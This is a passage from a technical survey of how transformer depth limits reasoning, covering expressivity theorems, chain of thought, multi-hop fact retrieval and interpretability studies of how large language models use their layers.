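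Attention can count because a head that attends equally to all earlier positions computes the share of them that have some property. A head in the next layer can then use a condition based on that share. Yang and colleagues prove that transformers with k layers recognise exactly the same sets of strings as C-RASP programs of depth k.

This equivalence holds for transformers that round their numbers to a fixed number of bits, however long the text is. The exception is the sums inside attention, which Yang and colleagues leave unrounded, rounding only the result. They do this because a head that attends equally to n positions gives each a weight of 1/n, which would round to zero for large enough n. The transformers have a causal mask but no position encodings, which tell a model where each token is in the text.

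Strings of alternating blocks of a's and b's that start with a can separate transformers by depth. The string "aabbba", for example, has three blocks. Recognising the strings with exactly k blocks takes k layers. The first layer can detect an "a", the second a "b" that comes after an "a", the third an "a" that comes after such a "b", and so on. The same layers can check that there are no extra blocks.

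Suppose a program of depth k could recognise strings with k + 1 blocks. We can draw a string as a path across a grid, with one step to the right for each a and one step up for each b. Each innermost comparison of counts, such as "more a's than b's", corresponds to a straight line across the grid and is true on one side of it.

A large enough grid always contains a rectangle that no line crosses, so each innermost comparison has the same result throughout the rectangle. Yang and colleagues fix the beginning and end of the string to force the path through this rectangle. They can then replace the innermost comparisons with simpler conditions, which reduces the program's depth by one and adds only one block to the fixed beginning.

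Repeating this reduces the depth to one. A depth-one program only compares totals, so it can't detect the order of letters in the unfixed part of the string. But if the fixed beginning ends in b and the fixed end consists of a's, filling the gap with "ba" gives k + 1 blocks, while "ab" gives k + 3. The program must treat the two strings alike, so it gets one of them wrong. More width doesn't help, because the argument applies to programs of any size.

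Yang and colleagues also trained transformers with 1 to 10 layers on a slightly easier version of the task. Every string had the right number of blocks, and at each position the model had to predict which symbols could come next, including the end of the string. The theory predicts that this version takes two fewer layers, or k − 2 layers for k blocks. The training set had 800 strings of 201 to 250 letters. A string counted as correct only if the model was right at every position.

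| Blocks | Predicted layers | Accuracy with one layer fewer | Accuracy with the predicted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 51% | 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 37% | 100% |
| 7 | 5 | 49% | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 95% |
| 9 | 7 | 66% | 95% |
| 10 | 8 | 77% | 96% |
| 11 | 9 | 31% | 96% |
| 12 | 10 | 27% | 62% |

Most models with the predicted depth did well, even on strings up to twice as long as the training strings. Here, training needed about as many layers to find a solution as a transformer needs to represent one. The exception is 12 blocks, where a 10-layer solution exists but training found only a partial one. Models one layer short of the prediction still got many strings right, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the theorem concerns strings of every length.

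The experiment used no position encodings, which makes the task much harder than it would be for an ordinary language model. If a head can attend to the previous token, a second layer can count the places where the letter changes, so two layers are enough for any number of blocks. Yang and colleagues prove a similar hierarchy for three common position encodings, but with a different set of strings. They expect shallower models to fail only on extremely long inputs.

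### Depth that grows with the input

These theorems compare one number of layers with the next, but another limit applies to every fixed number of layers. It uses the class TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of logic gates and a polynomial number of gates. These circuits include majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1 (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*).

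Merrill and Sabharwal showed earlier that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. This limit is the same for 12 layers as for 96, so it can't be used to distinguish between models of different fixed depths. TC⁰ is also a fairly large class. It includes multi-digit addition, because a circuit can work out all the carries in parallel, although Yuan and colleagues list addition among the tasks that fixed depth rules out.

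Tracking a state through a long sequence is harder. Suppose the input is a list of n shuffles of five objects in a row. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that no TC⁰ circuit can work out the final order for every n. If they are right, no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show that the number of layers has to grow only very slowly. A transformer can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. The same method works for every regular language, which is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. For n symbols, a transformer needs at most

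4 ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A 32-layer model can therefore handle any regular language up to 64 symbols, and an 80-layer model up to 262,144. A looped transformer needs eight layers instead of four for each doubling, but the same weights then work for every length.

A similar result holds for deciding whether a path connects two nodes of a graph. The distance covered again doubles, this time every two layers, and 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes. However, the construction also needs a blank token for every combination of three nodes, which is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 nodes, and some of its heads have no causal mask, so it is a poor guide to what a 32-layer language model can do with a graph in its prompt.

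To test how much depth training needs, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of shuffles. They measured the longest sequence on which the best model of each depth was at least 95 per cent accurate. The relation between the number of layers and this length n was close to

layers = 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8

The fit has r² = 0.93, and each doubling of the length took 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the construction. But the trained models needed far fewer layers overall. By the fitted formula, 24 layers are enough for about 310 shuffles, while the construction handles only 16 at that depth. The experiment supports the logarithmic growth, but it isn't evidence that the models learned this construction.

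Width was a poor substitute for depth. In six-layer models, each doubling of the width added only about seven shuffles. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need a width of more than 10¹⁴ to match the 24-layer model. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the tested widths of 128 to 1,024, but it agrees with Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with input length.

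If another widely believed conjecture holds, logarithmic depth is also not enough for some problems, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) relates looped transformers with blank tokens to circuits whose depth grows as log n, (log n)² and higher powers, so faster growth in depth corresponds to larger classes of problems.

### Writing steps down instead of adding layers

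A language model can also write out intermediate results before it answers, which is known as chain of thought. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so a result from the last layer at one token can feed every layer at the next. This is impossible within a single pass, however wide the model is.

On this task, writing out steps can replace extra layers. In the example with three functions, a one-layer model could write 2, 1 and 4 and then answer 7. Chen and colleagues prove that one layer is enough for L functions if the model writes about L steps, and that the model's size still grows only polylogarithmically.

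On tasks that allow doubling, such as the k-hop task, written steps are less efficient than extra layers. In a related result, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a model with a fixed number of layers remains within TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only as log n. Such a model probably can't recognize all regular languages, while a model with log n layers can. One reason is that a layer updates every position at once, while a written step adds only one token.

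Yuan and colleagues report in their survey that the model can handle every regular language if it writes a number of steps proportional to n. It could track 1,024 shuffles by writing down the order after each one, which would take about 1,024 written steps, compared with 45 layers in the construction.

Longer chains of thought can do more than logarithmic depth can. Yuan and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any circuit of T gates by writing T steps. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that raising the number of steps from t to t^(1+ε) makes new problems solvable, however small ε is.

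The written tokens have to carry results, though. Blank tokens pass no information from the last layer back to the first, so they can't replace the layers that a long sequential computation needs. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that blank tokens still let a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve additional problems, because they provide more positions to compute at. But Merrill and Sabharwal's result about width also covers blank tokens, so a polynomial number of them leaves the model within TC⁰.

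## Chaining facts in trained models

Pointer doubling would let a six-layer transformer follow a chain of up to 31 links. But researchers who look inside trained models often find a slower method that gains about one link per layer. This happens both with links given in the prompt, where doubling is possible, and with facts stored in the weights, where doubling is much harder.

### Climbing a tree one level per layer

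Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a model with six layers, one head per layer and a width of 128 to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's links, each as a parent followed by its child, then a goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, a node without children. The model has to output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

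At each node the model has to choose the child that leads to the goal. It works backwards from the goal, which is easier because a node can have two children but only one parent. Suppose the path is 7, 3, 9, 4, 12 and the model is at the root, 7.

| Layer | What the head does | Node added at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies each parent to its child's position, and the goal to the last position | 12 |
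| 2 | Finds the link "4 12" | 4 |
| 3 | Finds the link "9 4" | 9 |
| 4 | Finds the link "3 9" | 3 |
| 5 | Finds the link "7 3" | 7 |

Layer 5 arrives at the current node, so the next node on the path must be 3.

Brinkmann and colleagues use the name "deduction heads" for the heads that climb the tree. A deduction head copies the token before an earlier match, whereas an induction head copies the token after it. The deduction head forms its query from the node that the previous layer wrote (Q-composition) and copies the parent that the first layer placed at the child's position (V-composition). The first layer only prepares the links between children and parents, so six layers can climb at most five levels.

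To test this account, the researchers swapped the outputs of heads between trees. If the head in layer 3 only supplies the node two levels above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that share that node. For paths of up to five links, the model kept close to 100 per cent of its performance after the swaps. For longer paths, the account still described the first four layers well, but swapping the outputs of the last two heads made the model give high probability to wrong answers.

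For longer paths, the model climbs from the goal at the last position while also climbing from other nodes at some other positions. These other positions hold commas or tokens whose information the model has already copied elsewhere, so it can use them as working memory. If the model has climbed from the goal to node B at the last position and from B to A at another, it can join the two stretches.

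Brinkmann and colleagues confirmed that the model uses these stretches. They replaced them, after layer 4, with stretches from another tree, and this clearly changed the predictions when the goal was more than five links away. The replacement had very little effect at five links and none at four or fewer.

The last two layers also apply a heuristic. Each link they attend to lowers the logit of its child and raises that of its parent, but they do not attend to links that start at the current node. The logit of a leaf elsewhere in the tree is therefore only lowered, and for most other nodes the two effects roughly cancel out. The logit of a child of the current node is not lowered, and it is raised if that child has children of its own. This makes the model less likely to choose a dead end, which is often enough because long paths in these trees have few branches.

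The model works on several stretches of a path at once, which resembles doubling, but it doesn't do this systematically. A wide enough six-layer model that doubled systematically could solve every 16-node tree without guessing, because no path in such a tree has more than 15 links. But the model already got 99.7 per cent of paths right, so learning this method in training could have reduced the error only slightly.

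The analysis covers only prompts that list the links from the leaves upwards, although the training prompts were shuffled. Each node also had separate tokens for its roles as parent and child, which makes the search easier than in ordinary text.

### Why the order of stored facts matters

A question such as "Who is the mother of the singer of X?" requires two facts that a language model usually has to retrieve from its weights. The singer, called the bridge entity, is the result of the first hop and the starting point of the second.

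A fact stated in the prompt stays in the residual stream at its own position, so a head in any later layer can look it up, but a fact stored in the weights of layer 10 can only be used at layer 10. If the model retrieves the singer in layer 20 but stores the singer's mother in layer 10, it can answer questions about each fact separately and still fail to combine them in one forward pass.

The chance that a chain's facts are in the right layer order falls quickly as the number of hops grows. Suppose each fact is available in one randomly chosen layer, and no two facts in the chain share a layer. Two facts are then in the right order half of the time, and four facts only 1 time in 24. Storing every fact in two random layers helps, but less so for long chains.

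| Hops | Right order with one copy of each fact | Right order with two copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 83% |
| 3 | 17% | 52% |
| 4 | 4% | 25% |

These show why a model with dozens of layers may still fail at three or four hops. They are not predictions for real models, because training doesn't place facts at random.

Doubling doesn't easily avoid this. To join the last two hops of "the birthplace of the mother of the singer of X" before it has identified the singer, the model would need the birthplace of the mother of everyone who might be the singer. For 500 people, a table with one answer each takes about 4,500 bits, which would fit into the residual stream of GPT-2 small at 16-bit precision. For a million people, the table would take about 20 million bits, over 1,600 times what the stream can hold at one position.

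*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) constructs two k-layer transformers that answer k-hop questions. Let N be the number of entities and R the number of relations, such as "mother" or "birthplace".

In the first construction, the MLP in every layer contains a table of all N · R facts, and each layer applies one relation. Every fact is available at every step, so the order problem disappears, but the model has to store the same table k times.

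The second construction stores combinations in advance. The vector for each entity contains all the answers that k hops from that entity can reach, and each layer discards the branches that don't match the next relation. The width therefore has to grow in proportion to Rᵏ · log N. With 20 relations and four hops, each entity's vector has to store 160,000 answers.

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that a model that answers in a single pass needs either many bits in its attention and MLP weights or very large token vectors, although their lower bound is loose between the two extremes. The bound doesn't imply that k layers are necessary. If the model writes out each intermediate answer, one layer is enough for any number of hops, and the width only has to grow in proportion to R · log N + k.

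### Retrieving the first fact too late

In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues looked for the order problem in six Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia models, now several generations old, with 32 to 80 layers. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from the Wikidata database, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They dropped questions that a model still answered correctly without one of the parts, such as "Imagine" or "the performer of", because the model could be guessing from a familiar association.

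To find out which entity a vector encoded, the researchers inserted it into a separate prompt that led the model to name and describe an entity. At the last token of "Imagine", this revealed the bridge entity, John Lennon, in 41 to 78 per cent of cases across the models. The answer, Yoko Ono, appeared in later layers, at the end of the question. When the 40-layer Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared in layer 8 on average and the answer in layer 17.

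The models sometimes knew both facts separately but got the combined question wrong. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later in these cases than in successful ones. The gap relative to model depth was largest in Llama 3 8B, where the bridge entity appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failures and layer 8.9 in successes. In the other two models, it appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes, so a late first hop can't be the only reason for failure.

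Biran and colleagues then tried what they call back-patching. They took the vector at one position in a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. This let the early layers apply the facts they store to a result that normally arrives too late for them to use. Back-patching produced the right answer in 32 to 66 per cent of the failed cases, depending on the model and the position.

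That figure is optimistic because a case counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so some successes may be luck. Back-patching also gives the model more computation of every kind. The result fits the idea that later layers lack some facts, but it doesn't isolate that cause.

Shortcuts are a problem for all such tests. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may answer "United States" because her name and the country often occur together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training text.

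*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids memorised answers by teaching models invented facts. After fine-tuning, models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Perhaps pretraining makes a real fact available in more layers than brief fine-tuning does, which would help with the order problem. The experiment doesn't show where the models stored either fact, however.

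### How many layers and examples each hop needs

Training a model from scratch gives much more control. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) invented 500 people in five groups of 100, and 20 relations such as "instructor" and "teacher". Each relation links a person to a random person in the next group. The training text contained every individual fact, along with questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" and their final answers. The test used questions that were not in the training text.

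A model with the shape of GPT-2 small learned to answer questions with two, three and four hops almost perfectly, but each extra hop required about ten times as many training questions. The table shows the smallest training set tested that gave more than 80 per cent accuracy.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
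| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

At four hops the model had seen only an eighth of the combinations, so it did not just memorise them. The two-hop figure is an upper limit, because the researchers did not try a smaller amount. At three hops, accuracy was only 4.9 per cent with 100,000 questions, and at four hops it was only 6.3 per cent even with a million.

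The number of training examples a model needs to learn to chain facts depends mainly on the number of possible combinations of relations rather than the length of the chain. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from just 20,000 examples. The number of examples it needed rose quickly as they allowed more relations.

Deeper models did not need less data either. On a smaller version of the task, with 250 people and 10 relations, models with the shapes of GPT-2 medium (24 layers) and GPT-2 large (36 layers) needed the same numbers of three- and four-hop questions as the 12-layer model. The researchers trained each of these larger models only once per setting.

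Training on easier questions first greatly reduced the amount of data the model needed. When it learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and finally four-hop questions, it needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Even with the 132,000 easier questions included, the total was less than an eighth of the original amount. Mixing the same easier questions in from the start helped far less. In the staged training, early stages built the look-ups for the first hops, and later stages added look-ups on top of them.

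Yao and colleagues examined a model trained to answer four-hop questions. Simple classifiers could read all the bridge entities from the residual stream at the last token before the answer, but not reliably at any other position. The researchers then replaced the stream at that last token with the stream from a question that differed in only one bridge entity. The replacement mattered most in the first layer for the first entity, mainly in layers 2 and 3 for the second, and in still higher layers for later entities, so the model was following the chain one hop at a time.

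They also trained shallower models on the smaller version of the task, with amounts of data that were enough for a 12-layer model. The table shows the accuracy in per cent.

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

In these tests, models needed three layers to exceed 90 per cent accuracy on two hops, four layers on three hops and five layers on four hops, so each extra hop took one more layer. But the tests cover too few hops to establish that the required depth grows linearly. Pointer doubling, when the links are in the prompt, would take three, three and four layers for the same numbers of hops, so the two patterns differ by at most one layer. More data or longer training might also have let some of the shallower models succeed. The replacement experiment is better evidence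 of step-by-step retrieval than this table.

### A lower bound that depends on where heads look

Yao and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of relations, the number of layers L must satisfy

L ≥ k / (8 · p · d · H)

where p is the number of bits per number, d the width and H the number of heads per layer. The number of hops k may be at most the number of entities minus two. The theorem assumes that the attention patterns don't depend on which person the question names.

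The proof again splits the prompt between Alice and Bob. In "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", the relations come before the name, so Alice holds the relations and Bob holds "Jennifer". The causal mask lets Alice compute everything at her positions without the name. Bob then has four tokens left to process, from the name to the end of the prompt.

Because the name doesn't affect where the heads attend, Alice knows in advance how much each head will attend to each of her positions. For each head, she can add up her part and send Bob the result. This takes one vector for each of his four tokens, for every head in every layer, or 4 · L · H · d · p bits in total.

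Bob must find the answer for any name, so the message has to identify the entire function from names to answers. Yao and colleagues choose two relations that can form at least 1.5ᵏ different functions over k hops. Distinguishing these functions takes at least k · log₂ 1.5 bits, which is more than k / 2, and this proves the bound.

The assumption is reasonable for the mechanism they found. If the MLPs retrieve the facts, the heads only have to fetch the next relation, whose place in the question doesn't depend on the name. Without the assumption, the proof fails because Alice would not know which of her positions a head will attend to. It is an open question whether the bound would still hold. The theorem of Chen and colleagues doesn't need the assumption, but it covers a different task.

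The bound is also very weak at practical sizes. For the shape of GPT-2 small at 16-bit precision, 8 · p · d · H is about 1.2 million, so the theorem requires a second layer only beyond 1.2 million hops. The theorem describes a trade-off between depth and size rather than a need for one layer per hop. With a small, fixed set of entities, the method of Merrill and Sabharwal needs only a logarithmic number of layers, because a table for a combination of relations is small enough to store.

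### Two hops within a short prompt

If the order of stored facts were the only obstacle, pretrained models should easily manage two hops when the prompt contains all the facts. Allen-Zhu (2025) tested this in *Physics of Language Models* with prompts of seven short sentences. Three give the birth years of three people, three pair each of three other people with someone from the first group born in the same year, and the last is a question about the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3 per cent accuracy.

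Allen-Zhu trained transformers with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of filtered web text. Only the 8-billion-parameter models, which have 32 layers, clearly beat guessing, and their accuracy was only about 50 per cent. The advantage mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the sentences. Results were similar with other wordings and kinds of facts, such as cities and colleges.

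The same models found a birth year stated directly in a short prompt at least 99 per cent of the time, so their difficulty was in combining two look-ups. A lack of depth can't explain this, since three layers are enough for two hops in the k-hop construction. In Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments, transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters learned multi-hop retrieval when their training data included examples of it. Training on general web text seems to reward the skill too little for models to learn it, and Allen-Zhu recommends adding multi-hop examples early in pretraining.

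These models had only been pretrained, with no further training on instructions or reasoning, so their scores are a poor guide to how the finished models that companies release perform on such questions.

### Frontier models without written reasoning

More recent models can combine facts without writing anything down. Ryan Greenblatt tested this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* (Redwood Research, January 2026). The models had to answer questions immediately, using facts learned in training. For example, they had to name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died.

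Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of two-hop questions and 34 per cent of three-hop questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31 and 7 per cent correctly, and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. From two hops to three, Gemini's accuracy fell by a little under half and Opus 4's by more than three quarters. The order problem would produce a steep drop, but a question with more hops also gives a model more facts to get wrong.

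Greenblatt also found that two-hop accuracy rose smoothly as the prompt included more repeats of the question or more filler tokens. These add positions for computation, but no layers. So even if these models have enough layers for two hops, they don't always make full use of them without the extra positions.

Chaining within a single pass seems to be improving more slowly than reasoning in writing. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) measures progress by how long people need for the tasks that models can complete. Without written reasoning, this time doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. An earlier study of software tasks with written reasoning found a doubling time of 182 days. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since then to written reasoning rather than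 to more reasoning in a single pass.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, may be an exception. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes quick tests in which Astra answered many multi-hop questions without using any reasoning tokens. The author made up some of the questions, which makes memorised answers less likely, and considered the results "a big step up".

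The post suggests that Astra might run its layers in a loop. A second pass could then apply facts from early layers to the results of the first pass, much as back-patching does. Even one repetition could therefore help more than the added depth alone would suggest. But the looping is unconfirmed, and informal tests of a finished model can't separate the effect of looping from the effects of greater size or different training data.

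## What large language models do with extra layers

A small transformer trained only on long chains can learn to follow them one step at a time in successive layers. Large language models are trained on ordinary text, and their extra layers may only divide the same work into smaller steps.

Early evidence was mixed. Petty and colleagues (2023) compared deep, narrow transformers with shallow, wide ones that had the same number of parameters. After fine-tuning, the deeper models handled new combinations of familiar parts better, but the benefit of each added layer shrank quickly. Csordás and colleagues later cited this study as finding that depth doesn't help with such generalisation, which is stronger than the study's own conclusion. They also cited Gromov and colleagues (2024), who removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Performance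 on mathematics fell much more, so Csordás and colleagues looked for composition mainly in mathematics.

### What changes when a layer is missing

Most of their measurements come from Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on 10 random problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. They ran each problem once normally and once with a single layer skipped, and recorded what every later layer added to the residual stream. The influence of the skipped layer on a later layer is

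‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

where c is what the later layer normally adds and c′ is what it adds after the skip. For example, if a layer normally adds (3, 4) and now adds (3, 1), the difference has length 3 and the normal output has length 5, so the influence is 0.6. Csordás and colleagues kept the largest value over all positions and problems, so that a layer that matters only occasionally would still show up.

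Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on what later layers did, but about the same effect on the model's predictions. The late layers therefore contribute to the predictions mostly without building on each other's output.

In a separate test of whether later tokens reuse what a layer computes, the researchers skipped the layer only up to a chosen position and measured the effect only on the positions after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on those positions, apart from a few layers at the very top. Some decline is unavoidable, because a late layer has fewer layers above it in which heads could pass its output to later tokens. But a layer just past the middle still has nearly 40 layers above it, so this can't explain why the decline begins there.

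To find out what the late layers do instead, Csordás and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model. Its predictions quickly approached the model's final predictions from around the middle layers onward. The researchers conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines next-token probabilities. The 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 showed a similar pattern.

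The residual stream may contribute to this. It grows as layers add to it, so a late layer needs a larger output to change its direction. Larger weights in late layers could compensate, but most training includes weight decay, which discourages them. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's output relative to the stream dropped sharply near the middle layers, especially for attention. At about the same depth, layers switched from mostly erasing existing information to mostly strengthening it.

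### Late layers can still decide the answer

Refinement can involve more than small adjustments to the probabilities. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) tracks predictions through the layers of four models with up to 8 billion parameters, using the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer.

In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction after the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 per cent of the time, while the final prediction was one of them about a third of the time. By the last layer, the model had replaced almost 80 per cent of these early guesses. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

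On multiple-choice questions, the valid options usually reached the top ranks in the first half of the model, and the model chose between them in the second. To check this, the researchers took the vector at the answer position while the model was judging whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers.

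The layer at which a prediction appeared also varied with the token. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, words such as "the" became the top-ranked prediction at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. When Pythia-6.9B recalled a fact whose answer had three tokens, the first token appeared at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12.

Easier predictions can be read from earlier layers, but the model still runs every layer for every token. A prediction may appear late because the model has to retrieve a fact stored in a late layer, not because it needs a longer chain of attention heads.

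### Do harder problems reach deeper?

If a model solves a problem step by step, the later steps should happen in later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with residual erasure, which replaces the vector at one token, after one layer, with an average vector that carries no information about the particular problem. If this replacement no longer changes the answer, the model has finished using the information at that token's position.

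On an arithmetic problem, all tokens remained about equally important until the middle of the model, and erasing them after that had little effect. The numbers used in later steps did not stay important for longer. The results were less clear for a two-hop question, but erasing tokens in the second half of the model again had little effect. This is evidence against a strict left-to-right calculation. It is weaker evidence against a method that works on several parts at once, since such a method could read all the numbers early and combine them in a few layers.

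For a more systematic test, the researchers defined a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance:

depth score = (1 · e₁ + 2 · e₂ + … + L · e_L) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L)

Here e is how much skipping a layer affects future tokens. In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If the effect of the last layer rises from 1 to 4, the score rises to about 2.5.

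The score was calculated on 20 random examples at each difficulty level in MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and at each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions. It did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops.

This test could miss a small increase. In the models that Yao and colleagues trained on invented facts, each extra hop took about one more layer. At that rate, a four-hop question would need only two more layers than a two-hop question, out of 80 in Llama 3.1 70B. The depth score also counts only effects on future tokens, so it would largely miss a chain that starts and ends at the last token before the answer, which is where those models followed the chain.

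### A stretched version of a smaller model

If a deeper model performs new kinds of computation, its internal states should be hard to predict from those of a shallower model. Csordás and colleagues tested this with two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, the other with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's, about 1,300 maps in total.

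Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway through the small model best predicted a layer halfway through the large one. If the large model had first repeated the small model's work and then added something new, the best matches would have ended well before its last layer. The researchers conclude that the large model probably spreads similar computation over more layers. But they tested only one pair of models, and a good match between broad stages doesn't rule out new computations in the part that the maps fail to predict.

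*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* compares more models from the same family. In one of its measures, the "effective" depth ends at the layer where updates switch from erasing the residual stream to strengthening it. The table shows this depth on GSM8K as a share of each model's layers.

| Parameters | Layers | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
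| 1.5 billion | 28 | 61% | 75% | 61% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 43% | 75% | 61% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 65% | 69% | 65% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73% | 73% | 67% |

The reasoning-trained models, which learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, are much better at difficult problems but showed no consistent increase in effective depth. This suggests that they improved by reasoning over more tokens rather than by doing more computation in each forward pass.

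The share didn't change much on harder tasks either. For the 32-billion-parameter base model, it was 69 per cent on HellaSwag, which tests everyday language understanding, and 73 per cent on both GSM8K and the much harder AIME competition problems.

The percentages depend heavily on the measure. For that model on GSM8K, two measures based on the logit lens gave 91 and 94 per cent instead of 73. One of them put the reasoning-trained 1.5-billion-parameter model at 7 per cent on GSM8K but 75 and 89 per cent on the other two tasks. The paper acknowledges that its measures are somewhat unstable, so its results support the broad pattern better than any precise estimate of how many layers a model uses.

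### Longer chains of family relations

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) got a partly different answer from a more controlled test in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* They used CLUTRR, which generates short stories about family relations. In a two-hop story, Anna might have a son called Ben, who has a sister called Clara, and the model is asked what Clara is to Anna. The answer, "daughter", is a single token, so the model can't write down intermediate steps.

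The researchers varied only the chain length, from 2 to 10 hops, with 100 test stories per length. They tested open models with up to 14 billion parameters. In most of the smaller models, the logit lens began to show the right answer at about the same layer for every length. In some larger models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it showed the answer several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

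They also tracked how information moved between tokens by changing one relation in a story, which changed the model's answer, and then restoring the original vector at one position and one layer. If restoring it at the relation word brings back the original answer, later tokens have not yet received the changed information. If restoring it at the last token brings back the original answer, all the relevant information has reached that token.

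In longer stories, information about a relation generally moved from its word to other tokens at an earlier layer. It also reached the last token earlier on average, except in stories with more varied relations. Longer stories thus led pretrained models to start combining information sooner. This is consistent with the finding that late layers contribute little to later computation, since the additional activity was mostly in earlier layers.

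Curth and colleagues say the studies disagree partly because the earlier ones defined difficulty more loosely and averaged over many answer tokens. A difficult MATH problem may require more knowledge or a longer solution without needing a longer chain at any one token. If only one token in a long answer needs extra layers, averaging hides it. The measures also differ. The depth score tracks how strongly skipping a layer affects future tokens, while the family-relations study tracks when an answer becomes readable and where information has reached.

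Their own evidence on pretrained models is also limited. Many of the models answered poorly, and the patching tests used at most 30 stories per setting. In the main version, nearly all the relations in these stories were between siblings. Such relations often leave the answer unchanged, so a ten-hop story doesn't necessarily require ten separate steps.

Fine-tuning produced a clearer effect. The researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either adjusting all the weights or making small adjustments to the attention layers only. With both methods, the models started moving information earlier and finished later for longer chains. When all the weights could change, the right answer also became readable later for longer chains.

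But this full fine-tuning destroyed the models' general language ability, and the models did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops than on the lengths used in training. The models with adjusted attention layers kept their language ability and handled the longer stories well. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models may have used all their layers for the training lengths, leaving none for longer chains. Using more layers for a task therefore isn't always an advantage.

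### How prediction error falls with depth

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, approached the question through the loss. They distinguish three ways in which a model could use its layers:

- **Compositional assembly:** each layer builds more abstract features from those below it.
- **Procedural assembly:** the layers take small steps along a smooth path, and more layers follow the path more accurately.
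- **Ensemble averaging:** many layers make similar but imperfect contributions, and their errors partly cancel out.

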